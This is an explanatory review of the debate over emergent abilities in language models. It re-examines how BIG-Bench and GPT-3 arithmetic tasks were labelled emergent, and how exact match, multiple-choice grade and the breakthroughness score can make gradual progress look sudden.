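# Re-scoring the BIG-Bench emergent tasks with continuous metrics

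## What was claimed about sudden abilities, and how answers are scored

BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced 2022 suite of over 200 tasks for testing language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used published scores to list dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and some arithmetic tests from earlier work, on which models seemed to gain an ability suddenly as they grew. Small models did no better than guessing, but models past some size did much better. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that much of this suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers, and that it would disappear if they scored the same answers in other ways. The argument also matters outside benchmarking, because abilities that appear without warning might include dangerous ones.

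### What a language model produces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a group of digits. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that a token averaged about 0.7 of a word for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce an answer, software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities.

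Different models split numbers into tokens differently. PaLM and the early LLaMA models use one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits and split from the left, so 9724 becomes "972" and "4". The split affects how well a model adds. Singh and Strouse report in *Tokenization counts* (2024) that using commas to make GPT-3.5 group digits from the right raised its accuracy on addition from 75.6% to 97.8%. Model makers still take different approaches. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models use single-digit tokens, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's latest open models use multi-digit tokens.

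Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next in a large body of text. Success is measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

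This loss falls regularly as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the loss with a power law, L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Brown and colleagues used GPT-3 to follow the corresponding trend in training computation for another two orders of magnitude and saw only small departures from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, adds a floor below which the loss does not fall, notes that the slope can differ between regimes, and advises treating the law as a local empirical model.

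### Families, scale and few-shot tests

A model family is a set of models that share a design and differ in size. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues' table lists thirteen sizes of LaMDA and three of PaLM, both Google families.

"Scale" means either the parameter count or the training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A common approximation for the computation is six times the parameters times the training tokens. For the largest GPT-3, that gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ in the table. The two measures mostly rise together within a model family, so either can go on the horizontal axis with little difference, but the choice can matter when comparing families. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its Gopher but used about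 as much computation.

A plot of score against scale therefore has very few points on it. The two largest models in the GPT-3 family, for example, have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a factor of more than 13. A "sudden" jump on such a plot is one that happened somewhere between two neighbouring models, which can differ greatly in size.

Most of the tests at issue used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. The model continues the text, and its parameters do not change. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, and also tried one (one-shot) and none (zero-shot, with only an instruction). The BIG-Bench curves in the 2022 paper come from prompts with two examples.

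### The definition of an emergent ability

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The score stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. The chance score depends on the task. Guessing among four options gets 25% on average, while guessing the sum of two large numbers gets close to 0%.

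Three-digit addition is a typical case, and Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, had already used it to make a similar point. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. (The next section has the rest of the tasks.)

Ganguli and colleagues argue that a sudden improvement on one task doesn't contradict the smooth fall in the loss, because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, and a part can change quickly while the whole changes slowly. They compare it to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. Finding out whether the model's progress on addition was smooth therefore requires looking at addition itself, since the overall loss does not settle it.

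Schaeffer and colleagues split the claim into two parts. The first is sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present all at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said beforehand at what scale this would happen. Either can occur without the other. For example, a steep rise would be predictable if it always came at the same value of the loss, and a gradual rise can still surprise people.

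The 2022 paper bases the second part on the absence of an ability in small models, and says that *thus* nobody can predict the ability by extrapolating from them. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a score is only one way of measuring what a small model does. A row of zero scores does extrapolate to more zeros, but if a different measurement of the same model is already changing, one could extrapolate from that instead. The paper also does not treat the threshold as a fixed property of an ability, and says that better data or better training should lower it.

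### Scoring a sum

Suppose a model that uses one token per digit is asked to compute 4237 + 5487. The target is 9724. Exact match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. Per-token accuracy is the share of target tokens that the model gets right, position by position. Token edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target, so lower is better. Four possible outputs would score as follows.

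| Output | Exact match | Per-token accuracy | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9724 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 9714 | 0 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| 724 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| 1358 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 4 |

The output 9714 results from failing to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, a type of error that Brown and colleagues often saw in GPT-3's wrong answers. Under exact match it scores zero, the same as 1358, which is unrelated to the sum. The two partial-credit rules treat 724 differently. Its per-token accuracy is zero because every digit is one place too far left, but its edit distance is only one because inserting the missing first digit corrects it.

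Partial credit also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If the correct answer is 9724 and the model outputs 9714, its per-token accuracy is 75% when each digit is a token. If the model instead splits 9724 into "972" and "4", one of the two tokens is wrong and the accuracy is 50%.

These rules use only the model's output text, while log-likelihood uses the probabilities the model assigns. It is the logarithm of the probability of the whole correct answer. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each calculated given the correct earlier tokens. Suppose a small model gives the four correct digits probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.3. The product is 0.0027 and the log-likelihood is about −5.9. A larger model gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, for a product of about 0.26 and a log-likelihood of about −1.35. If the larger model assigns 0.5 to the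 incorrect digit 1 in the third place, greedy decoding still picks that digit. Both models then score 0 on exact match, though the larger one gives the correct answer a much higher probability. The cross-entropy loss on that answer is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens, or 1.48 for the small model and 0.34 for the larger.

### Scoring a four-option question

Now take a question with options: which planet is closest to the Sun, Venus, Mercury, Mars or Earth? In this kind of test the model need not write anything. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, set out the usual procedure. The evaluator reads off the log-likelihood of each option as a continuation of the question, turns it into a probability, discards all the other things the model might have written, and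 rescales so that the four options add up to 1. Say the raw probabilities are 0.08 for Venus, 0.06 for Mercury, 0.04 for Mars and 0.02 for Earth. They sum to 0.20, and after rescaling they are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. (When options differ in length, evaluators often compare likelihood per token, since a longer answer would otherwise lose merely by being longer.)

The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Venus is ahead, so the model gets 0.

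The Brier score is the squared difference between each option's predicted probability and its true outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), summed over the options. Lower is better. In this example, the score is (1 − 0.30)² + 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.70. A model that gave every option 0.25 would score 0.75, and a model that was certain of Mercury would score 0. When there are only two possible outcomes, some authors count just the first term, the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct outcome.

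Suppose two larger models in the family give the following.

| Model | Mercury | Venus | Mars | Earth | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Large | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.52 |

Most of the improvement occurs between the small and medium models, but the grade does not change until the next step, when a shift of 0.03 in probability makes Mercury the most likely answer.

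The rescaling also makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the raw probability of Mercury, the correct answer, rose from 0.06 to 0.09 while that of Venus rose from 0.08 to 0.15 and the other two did not change, Mercury's log-likelihood would improve but its rescaled share would still be 0.30.

### Thresholds and powers

Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish two ways that scoring can hide gradual progress. Multiple-choice grade is *discontinuous*, because an arbitrarily small shift in probability can carry a question across a threshold. Exact match, on their account, is *nonlinear*. A four-token answer is right only if all four tokens are, so the expected score is roughly the per-token probability raised to the fourth power. As that probability rises, the score stays close to zero for a long time and then increases steeply but continuously.

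Token edit distance is close to linear in per-token accuracy. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, the expected distance is about L(1 − p), so it falls by the same amount for each equal gain in p. Extra or missing tokens make this relationship slightly inexact. The Brier score is quadratic rather than linear, but it has no threshold and changes whenever the probabilities do.

However, a threshold on each question is not enough to produce a jump on the plot, because published scores are averages over many questions. If the questions cross their thresholds at different model sizes, the average rises gradually, and it jumps only if many of them cross at about the same size. An explanation that works for long sums may therefore not apply to the multiple-choice tasks, which need a separate check.

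Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that scoring long answers by exact match may make compounding small improvements look like emergence. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because multiple-choice tasks showed jumps too. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the choice of scoring rule the main explanation. They propose testing this by holding the models' outputs fixed and changing only the rule. If an ability really appears all at once, they reason, the jump should show up under every reasonable rule.

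What counts as "reasonable" depends on how the answer will be used. Someone who needs the sum can't use a wrong answer like 9714, so exact match is the right metric for them, whatever shape it gives the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. But the re-scoring was meant to find out whether the models changed suddenly or only their scores did, which is a separate question from which metric is most useful.

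## Which BIG-Bench and arithmetic tasks were called emergent

Wei and colleagues identified the emergent tasks by hand. Two of them classified all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by how the scores of the GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM models changed with size. They called a task emergent if it met their paper's definition, smoothly increasing if the score climbed predictably, and flat if no model did better than guessing. They also split the emergent tasks into those that first emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and those that first emerged with PaLM.

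Their appendix names every task. Counting the names gives these totals.

| Class | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | date understanding, object counting, unit conversion |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | modified arithmetic, word unscrambling, sports understanding |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | Persian question answering, English proverbs, logical fallacy detection |
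| Flat | 45 | checkmate in one, sudoku, multistep arithmetic |
| None of these | 40 | TruthfulQA, spelling bee, movie recommendation |

About a third of the suite's tasks, 67 of 210, are emergent, slightly more than the number that are smooth. Another 40 fall outside the main categories. On 27 of these, the models beat chance but model size made no clear difference, and on five, larger models did worse. Three had too few examples, three had incomplete results, and two did not fit any category.

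A task's name is a poor guide to its class, especially for arithmetic. Five versions of "simple arithmetic" are smoothly increasing, "modified arithmetic" is emergent with GPT-3, "elementary math QA" is emergent with PaLM, and "multistep arithmetic" is flat. The task named just "arithmetic" is one of two that fit no class, because performance on it rose sharply at 1 billion parameters, a much smaller scale than for any task in the emergent classes. A claim that arithmetic is emergent is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the task.

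### The best-known cases

Wei and colleagues chose four BIG-Bench tasks for their main figure: modified arithmetic, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), word unscrambling and Persian question answering. They write that performance on arithmetic and on the other three tasks starts to rise sharply at around the same scale. Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* is more exact, grouping the BIG-Bench tasks by the model at which each one emerged. The last column below follows his grouping.

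| Task | What the model must do | Scoring rule | Emerged at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified arithmetic | Add and subtract 3-digit numbers, multiply 2-digit numbers | Exact match | GPT-3 13B |
| IPA transliteration | Convert text from phonetic symbols | BLEU | GPT-3 175B |
| Word unscrambling | Recover a word from its scrambled letters | Exact match | LaMDA 137B |
| Sports understanding | Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | Choice of two labels | LaMDA 137B |
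| Persian question answering | Pick the answer to a question in Persian | Accuracy over fixed options | PaLM 62B |

BLEU measures how many words and short runs of words the output shares with the target, so it gives some partial credit. Kim created the sports task and, in *1 Year of a Challenging Big-Bench Task*, gives the example sentence that Tom Brady made a layup in the NBA Final. The right answer is "implausible" because Brady played American football.

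"Around the same scale" understates the differences, since PaLM 62B took more than twelve times as much training computation as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. The threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. On modified arithmetic, GPT-3 first scores clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, while LaMDA does so at 68 billion and about 10²³, roughly five times as much on either measure. The next smaller LaMDA model used almost the same computation as the 13-billion GPT-3 and still scored close to zero.

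### GPT-3's sums

The arithmetic results are older than BIG-Bench. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems for each operation, put 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted only answers that were exactly right. To check whether GPT-3 might have memorised the answers, they searched its training data for the three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions, so memorisation can explain very little of the score. The few-shot results for three of the operations, in per cent, were as follows.

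| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 350M | 4.1 | 0.45 | 2.90 |
| 760M | 3.5 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| 1.3B | 4.5 | 0.55 | 2.85 |
| 2.7B | 8.9 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 6.7B | 11.9 | 0.90 | 6.10 |
| 13B | 55.5 | 8.40 | 7.05 |
| 175B | 100 | 80.4 | 29.2 |

Ganguli and colleagues compared the middle column to a hockey stick. They place the transition between 6 and 175 billion parameters, depending on the operation and the number of digits.

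Wei and colleagues name a single model size at which each ability emerges. For three-digit addition and subtraction it is 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 still gets about eleven additions in twelve wrong. For four- and five-digit problems it is 175 billion, where GPT-3 solves about a quarter of the four-digit ones and a tenth of the five-digit ones. In this literature, an emergence scale is the size of the smallest tested model that scores clearly above chance, which may be far below the size needed for reliable answers.

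Where the scores in the table start to rise depends on what counts as the floor. The chance of guessing a two-digit sum is very low, so the 2.7-billion-parameter model is already well above chance at 8.9%, though the jump at 13 billion is more noticeable. There is a small difference on three-digit sums too, where the smallest model got 3 of 2,000 right and the 6.7-billion model got 18.

### The list of 137 abilities

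Many accounts of emergence mention 137 emergent abilities, and some attribute the list to the wrong document. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, send readers to the appendix of the 2022 paper for it. It isn't there. The appendix classifies the BIG-Bench tasks, and the list of 137 is in Wei's blog post. The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, a press report, has this right and describes the number as Wei's own tally. (The largest LaMDA model happens to have 137 billion parameters, which has nothing to do with it.)

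The total breaks down like this:

| Source of the abilities | Number |
|---|---|
| BIG-Bench tasks | 67 |
| MMLU topics | 51 |
| Tasks from individual papers | 7 |
| Prompting and training techniques | 12 |

The 67 BIG-Bench tasks are those labeled emergent in the paper's appendix, and they make up just under half of the list. MMLU is a separate benchmark of exam questions on 57 topics, and Wei counts 51 of those topics as one ability each. The seven abilities from individual papers include GPT-3's long additions and subtractions. The list also includes techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This technique is on the list because it only began to help once models were large enough.

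The count of 137 abilities therefore includes very unequal items. High-school geography and high-school psychology count as two abilities, and so do three-digit sums and longer ones. Dividing the same results differently would give a different total, but the argument about scoring doesn't depend on the total.

Wei's grouping of the tasks by model is more useful than his total because it shows where on the curves the scores rise. Of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 15 emerged at GPT-3 175B, 8 at LaMDA 137B and 25 at PaLM 540B, each the largest model in its family. For these 48 tasks, the evidence of a jump within the family Wei names is one high score at the largest size. One point isn't enough to tell whether the score rose sharply and levelled off or had just begun a long climb. PaLM has only three sizes, so for its 25 tasks the flat part of the curve consists of two models, and the 540B model is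 almost nine times larger than the bigger of them.

### Which kinds of task emerged

Wei and colleagues looked for features that the emergent tasks shared, which could help predict which abilities would emerge next. They used the keywords, such as "common sense" or "multilingual", that contributors had attached to their BIG-Bench tasks. Keywords attached to more tasks would naturally include more emergent ones, so the team compared percentages rather than counts. They left out the 40 unclassifiable tasks and any keyword with fewer than five tasks.

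Analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares of emergent tasks. Logical reasoning and causal reasoning did not stand out. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, which surprised the authors because some of the first examples of emergence were in arithmetic. They concluded that there was no clear trend.

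That conclusion seems right, and the data could hardly have supported a stronger one. Most keywords had fewer than 20 tasks, and for a keyword with five, reclassifying one task changes the percentage by 20 points. Near-duplicates also count separately, so if the five versions of simple arithmetic all carry the arithmetic tag, each one lowers that tag's percentage. The plain arithmetic task, on which performance did rise suddenly, is among the 40 that the comparison leaves out. Arithmetic's low rank may therefore reflect how contributors split up their tasks more than how models learn to add.

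The flat tasks fit expectations better. Eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat, as one might expect of models that take only text as input. Tasks involving computer code, long contexts or several steps also tended to be flat.

### Doubts about the labels

Wei and colleagues concede that their definition is subjective because it depends on what "near-random" means. They set no numerical cut-off, arguing that any rule they chose would also be subjective. Instead, they report that both annotators were confident about every task they labelled emergent, and they note that anyone can inspect the published list. However, agreement between two co-authors is a weak check, especially when both are writing a paper about emergence.

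At least one hand-annotated label conflicts with the BIG-Bench team's own automatic score for jumps. Berti and colleagues report that this score was high for figure-of-speech detection, modified arithmetic and a periodic table task. The hand annotation matches the score for the first two but lists the periodic table task as smoothly increasing.

Some test sets were also tiny. The logical arguments task, which the annotators called emergent, has 32 items, and Wei and colleagues note that this may add noise to its curve. Each item changes the score by about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the 2,000 sums that GPT-3 had to do. Chance matters more than this coarse resolution. On a four-option test with 32 items, a model that guesses gets 8 right on average but could easily get anywhere from 4 to 12 (about 13% to 38%), so a modest rise could be luck. The annotators set aside three other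 tasks for having too few examples, but it isn't clear what minimum they used.

Very similar word puzzles can show smooth, sudden or no improvement with model size under different test conditions. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 five word puzzles of their own, with 100 solved examples in each prompt, and performance generally improved smoothly with size. When they scrambled all but the first and last two letters of a word, the share of words that GPT-3 recovered rose from 1.9% for the smallest model to 12.6% at 2.7 billion parameters and 39.7% for the largest. When they rotated the letters of a word, the share rose from 4.6% for the smallest model to 37.9% for the largest. On BIG-Bench, word unscrambling is emergent and "cycled letters" is flat. The number of examples may be part of the reason, because the largest GPT-3 solved only 21.7% of the rotated words with one example and 3.7% with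 none. The tests also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not settle the cause.

In their main figure, Wei and colleagues present TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, as an emergent ability of DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher scored no better than chance until its largest size, 280 billion parameters, when it scored more than 20 points above chance. The same paper's BIG-Bench classification, which relies on other model families, lists TruthfulQA among the 27 tasks on which models beat chance but size made no clear difference.

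### Tasks that a smaller model could do

On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B scored near chance while PaLM 62B scored above it. PaLM 62B has far fewer parameters than either model, and its training used slightly less computation than GPT-3's and about half as much as LaMDA's. The tasks include Persian question answering, spotting anachronisms, naming a film from emoji, reading comprehension questions from the GRE (an American graduate admissions exam) and logic grid puzzles.

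Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that size is only one of the factors that determine whether a model has an ability. They suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from design choices such as giving each digit its own token. More multilingual text could easily explain the result on the Persian task, but it is less obvious how it would help with logic puzzles. These explanations remain guesses because nobody trained versions of PaLM with these features removed one at a time, which would have been very expensive.

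Wei's grouping suggests that the true number is 17. He lists three more tasks as emerging at PaLM 8B: debugging code, recognising when a question gives sufficient information, and reading comprehension in Persian. They fit the emergent label poorly, because PaLM 8B is the smallest PaLM model and so no smaller one failed at them. Here the label means only that PaLM 8B could do something that much larger models from other families could not. That difference between families may well have been surprising, but it is not evidence of a jump as a model grows.

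These cases also make unpredictability harder to assess. Someone who plotted GPT-3 and LaMDA scores against computation would not have predicted PaLM 62B's success on the 14 tasks. But if a change in the training data caused that success, even a smooth curve of scores against size would have been little help in predicting it.

### Where the tasks stand now

The classes describe what models could do in 2022, and some labels soon went out of date. Kim submitted the sports task in 2021 and considered it essentially solved a little over a year later.

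Wei and colleagues treat the "flat" tasks as candidates for later emergence. They had a precedent in Word in Context, a task outside BIG-Bench that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, but PaLM 540B later scored above chance without the major redesign they had proposed.

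Most of the evidence on how models from 2025 and 2026 perform on these tasks is indirect. Evaluators now tend to report results on harder tests, or to give one overall score for BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks, without scores for each task. Still, related results leave little doubt that these models can do the simple sums. Berti and colleagues cite a score of 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in which the arithmetic is only one step of each solution. They also question how far findings about the older models apply to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

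## The breakthroughness score and the metrics it flags

The hand labels depend on two people's reading of the curves. The BIG-Bench team also devised an automatic measure of sudden improvement, called breakthroughness, and a companion measure of steady improvement, called linearity. Schaeffer and colleagues later used breakthroughness, which they call the emergence score, to find out which metrics are associated with jumps.

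### The two formulas

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reproduce both formulas. Take one task, one scoring rule and one model family, put the models in order of size, and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. A step is the difference between two neighbouring scores. Then:

breakthroughness = I(y) / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = I(y) / √(mean of the squared steps)

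I(y) = sign(argmax y − argmin y) × (max y − min y)

I(y) is the signed gap between the highest and lowest scores in the model family. Argmax and argmin are the positions of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models when the family is ordered by size. The sign is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one, and negative if it is smaller. On a metric where lower is better, improvement with size therefore gives a negative sign unless the scores are flipped first.

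The denominators give a typical step size. Squaring makes a fall of 3 points count the same as a rise of 3, and the square root converts the result back to points. Because the numerator and denominator are both in points, the ratio is the same whether scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

Breakthroughness and linearity differ only in the kind of average in the denominator. Breakthroughness uses the root of the median square, which for an odd number of steps is the size of the middle step when the steps are ranked by size. One huge step increases the numerator but doesn't change the middle step, so breakthroughness rises. Linearity uses the mean, which includes the huge step, so its denominator grows along with its numerator.

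If a family has k steps and its scores never fall, linearity ranges from √k (a single jump) to k (equal steps). Breakthroughness also equals k when the steps are equal, but it has no upper limit.

### What drives the score

The table applies both formulas to four imaginary families of four models. The second row is an example from Berti and colleagues.

| Scores (%) | Middle step | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
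|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 33.3, 61.7, 90 | 28.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 10 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 5, 5.1, 5.2, 90 | 0.1 | 850 | 1.7 |
| 5, 5, 5, 90 | 0 | undefined | 1.7 |

In the second row the steps are 5, 10 and 70, and their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median square is 100 and its root is 10, so breakthroughness is 85/10 = 8.5. The mean square is 1,675 and its root is 40.9, so linearity is 85/40.9, or about 2.1.

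Between the second and third rows, the largest step grows by about a fifth, from 70 to 84.8 points, while breakthroughness becomes a hundred times larger, almost entirely because the small models' scores are now nearly identical. In the last row those scores are exactly identical, so the middle step is zero and the formula divides by zero. Anyone using the score has to decide separately how to treat this row, which has the cleanest jump in the table.

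Breakthroughness also depends on the choice of model sizes, even when the abilities of the original four models stay the same. Adding two more small models that score 5% to the second row doubles breakthroughness to 17, and adding four makes it undefined. If the developer had instead trained two models between the last two, scoring 43% and 67%, breakthroughness would fall to 3.7.

Breakthroughness can't detect a jump in a model family with only three sizes. Three sizes give two steps, and the median of two numbers is by convention their mean, so breakthroughness equals linearity and can't exceed 2. PaLM has only three sizes, and 42 of the 67 emergent tasks first emerged with it, so the score and the hand labels can't be measuring the same thing.

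Exact match tends to produce high breakthroughness scores because small models often score zero or close to it. It can also raise breakthroughness when models improve evenly. Suppose eight models give each correct token a probability of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9. These probabilities have a breakthroughness of 7. If an answer has four tokens, the expected exact-match scores are the fourth powers of the probabilities, and breakthroughness rises to 9.8. With ten tokens, it rises to 69.

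Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks that were emergent for LaMDA, three scored by exact match or BLEU and three by accuracy over fixed options. On all six, models up to about 27 billion parameters scored close to random. Most of the steps between LaMDA's thirteen sizes fall in this flat part of the curve, so the median change in score from one size to the next is small.

Multiple-choice scores have a different floor. A model that guesses on 1,000 four-option questions gets 25%, give or take 1.4 points. If small models guessed independently, neighbouring ones would typically differ by about 1.3 points, and even a jump from 25% to 100% would give a breakthroughness of only about 57. (Small models may instead favour the same option every time, which would make their scores more alike and breakthroughness higher.)

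The size of the test set also limits the score. If each of N questions is scored 0 or 1, the smallest nonzero step is 1/N. With an odd number of steps, breakthroughness is then either undefined or at most N, which is 32 for the logical arguments task.

### The score applied to GPT-3's sums

The GPT-3 arithmetic results are a real example. These values follow from the eight models' scores in the previous section. Eight evenly spaced scores would give 7 in both of the last two columns.

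| Operation | Range (points) | Middle step (points) | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 98.0 | 3.00 | 33 | 4.1 |
| 3-digit addition | 80.25 | 0.25 | 321 | 2.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 27.85 | 1.40 | 20 | 3.3 |

Three-digit addition scores almost ten times higher than two-digit addition, despite its smaller range, because its middle step is only 0.25 percentage points, or five sums out of 2,000. Chance can easily produce a difference that large between two models that each get about 0.5% of the sums right. A new set of 2,000 problems could therefore move the score by a hundred or more in either direction, even with the same models.

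That makes the exact value hard to interpret. A value of 321 indicates a long flat stretch followed by a large rise, but it doesn't mean that three-digit addition would again be ten times as sudden as two-digit addition if the test were repeated.

### Which metrics the score flags

If metrics cause the jumps, the jumps should occur mostly under a few metrics. To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at combinations of a task, a metric and a model family, which they call triplets.

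BIG-Bench assigns each task one of 39 preferred metrics. The breakthroughness score flags possible emergence under at most five of them, including exact match, multiple-choice grade and ROUGE-L-Sum. ROUGE-L-Sum measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares with the reference texts. It gives partial credit, but Schaeffer and colleagues class it as a sharp metric because in their simulations it dropped steeply when the per-token error rate rose slightly, for instance from 0.05 to 0.1.

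"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" says that a high breakthroughness score only suggests emergence, so it also checks the hand annotations from Wei's list. In those annotations, emergent abilities appear under four of the 39 metrics, and multiple-choice grade and exact match account for more than 92% of the cases.

The 92% figure comes from the hand annotations, not from the breakthroughness score, and it only describes which metric each case already used. The other 8% or so are cases with a different preferred metric. Nobody had re-scored them for this count, so it can't show that they stayed emergent or that the 92% would stop being emergent under another rule. Zhao and colleagues misread the figure when they cite it as evidence that 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with high breakthroughness remain emergent after a change of metric.

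### How common the two metrics are

The 92% figure supports the argument about scoring only if the two metrics are less common among BIG-Bench tasks in general. If 92% of all tasks used them, a random selection of tasks would give about the same figure. Schaeffer and colleagues don't make this comparison, but other researchers have published counts for parts of the benchmark that allow a rough one.

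The most direct count comes from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), which filtered BIG-Bench to get a clean subset for its own experiments. It started with 212 tasks and removed those that run as programs, have subtasks, have fewer than 150 examples or lack a reported baseline. Of the 67 tasks left, 57 (85%) used multiple choice or exact match. These are not the same 67 tasks that the annotators called emergent. The ten that used other metrics include IPA transliteration, which the annotators did call emergent.

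Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) give a second figure in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* They collected BIG-Bench results for several model families and dropped the tasks that run as programs and the subtasks on which every model scored zero. Of the remaining records, 93% had exact match, multiple-choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum as their preferred metric, and they kept only those. Each record is one model's result on one task or subtask with a given number of examples in the prompt, so tasks with many subtasks count many times. The share for exact match and multiple-choice grade alone must be lower than 93%, but Ye and colleagues don't report it.

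Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, used 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, excluding any with 1,000 or more examples. So at least a third of the suite is multiple choice.

None of these counts covers the whole benchmark, but they suggest that the two metrics are very common among ordinary question-and-answer tasks. If about 85% of tasks in the full suite use them and each emergent task counts as one case, we would expect about 57 of the 67 emergent tasks to use them even if metrics had nothing to do with emergence. The observed share implies about 62. The difference of five tasks could well be chance, especially since the 85% is an estimate from 67 tasks.

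Under the same assumption, about 179 of the 210 tasks that Wei and colleagues classified would use one of the two metrics, and 31 would use something else. About 35% of the first group would be emergent, compared with about 16% of the second. That would fit the idea that the two metrics make jumps more likely, though jumps would also occur under other metrics. If the true share of tasks using the two metrics is closer to 92%, the difference disappears.

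The finding that at most five of 39 metrics show emergence has a similar weakness, because a metric used on one task counts the same as one used on a hundred. Three metrics cover 93% of the records that Ye and colleagues examined at that step. The other 36 cover the remaining 7%, plus about 42 tasks that run as programs. Most metrics therefore had few chances to show a jump. Some also measure things that are not abilities in the usual sense, such as gender bias, so finding no emergent ability under them means little.

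Even with an exact base rate, the tally of metrics would not show that exact match causes the jumps, because the tasks that use it differ from the others in more than their scoring. They may need longer answers or more steps of reasoning, which could also cause jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem on a few tasks by re-scoring the same outputs with different metrics, and those comparisons are much better evidence than the tally.

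### Where to put the cut-off

Someone who wants to count emergent cases with breakthroughness has to choose a value above which a case counts. Berti and colleagues say that Schaeffer and colleagues used a threshold of 100, and they object that this is too strict. They argue that values between 20 and 100 might reasonably count as well. (Where Schaeffer and colleagues define the score, they give no cut-off.)

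The objection is fair, since a threshold of 100 would exclude GPT-3's two-digit addition, despite its jump at 13 billion parameters. A stricter threshold also makes it easier to conclude that few metrics show emergence. But Berti and colleagues don't recount the metrics with a lower threshold, so it isn't clear how much the result would change.

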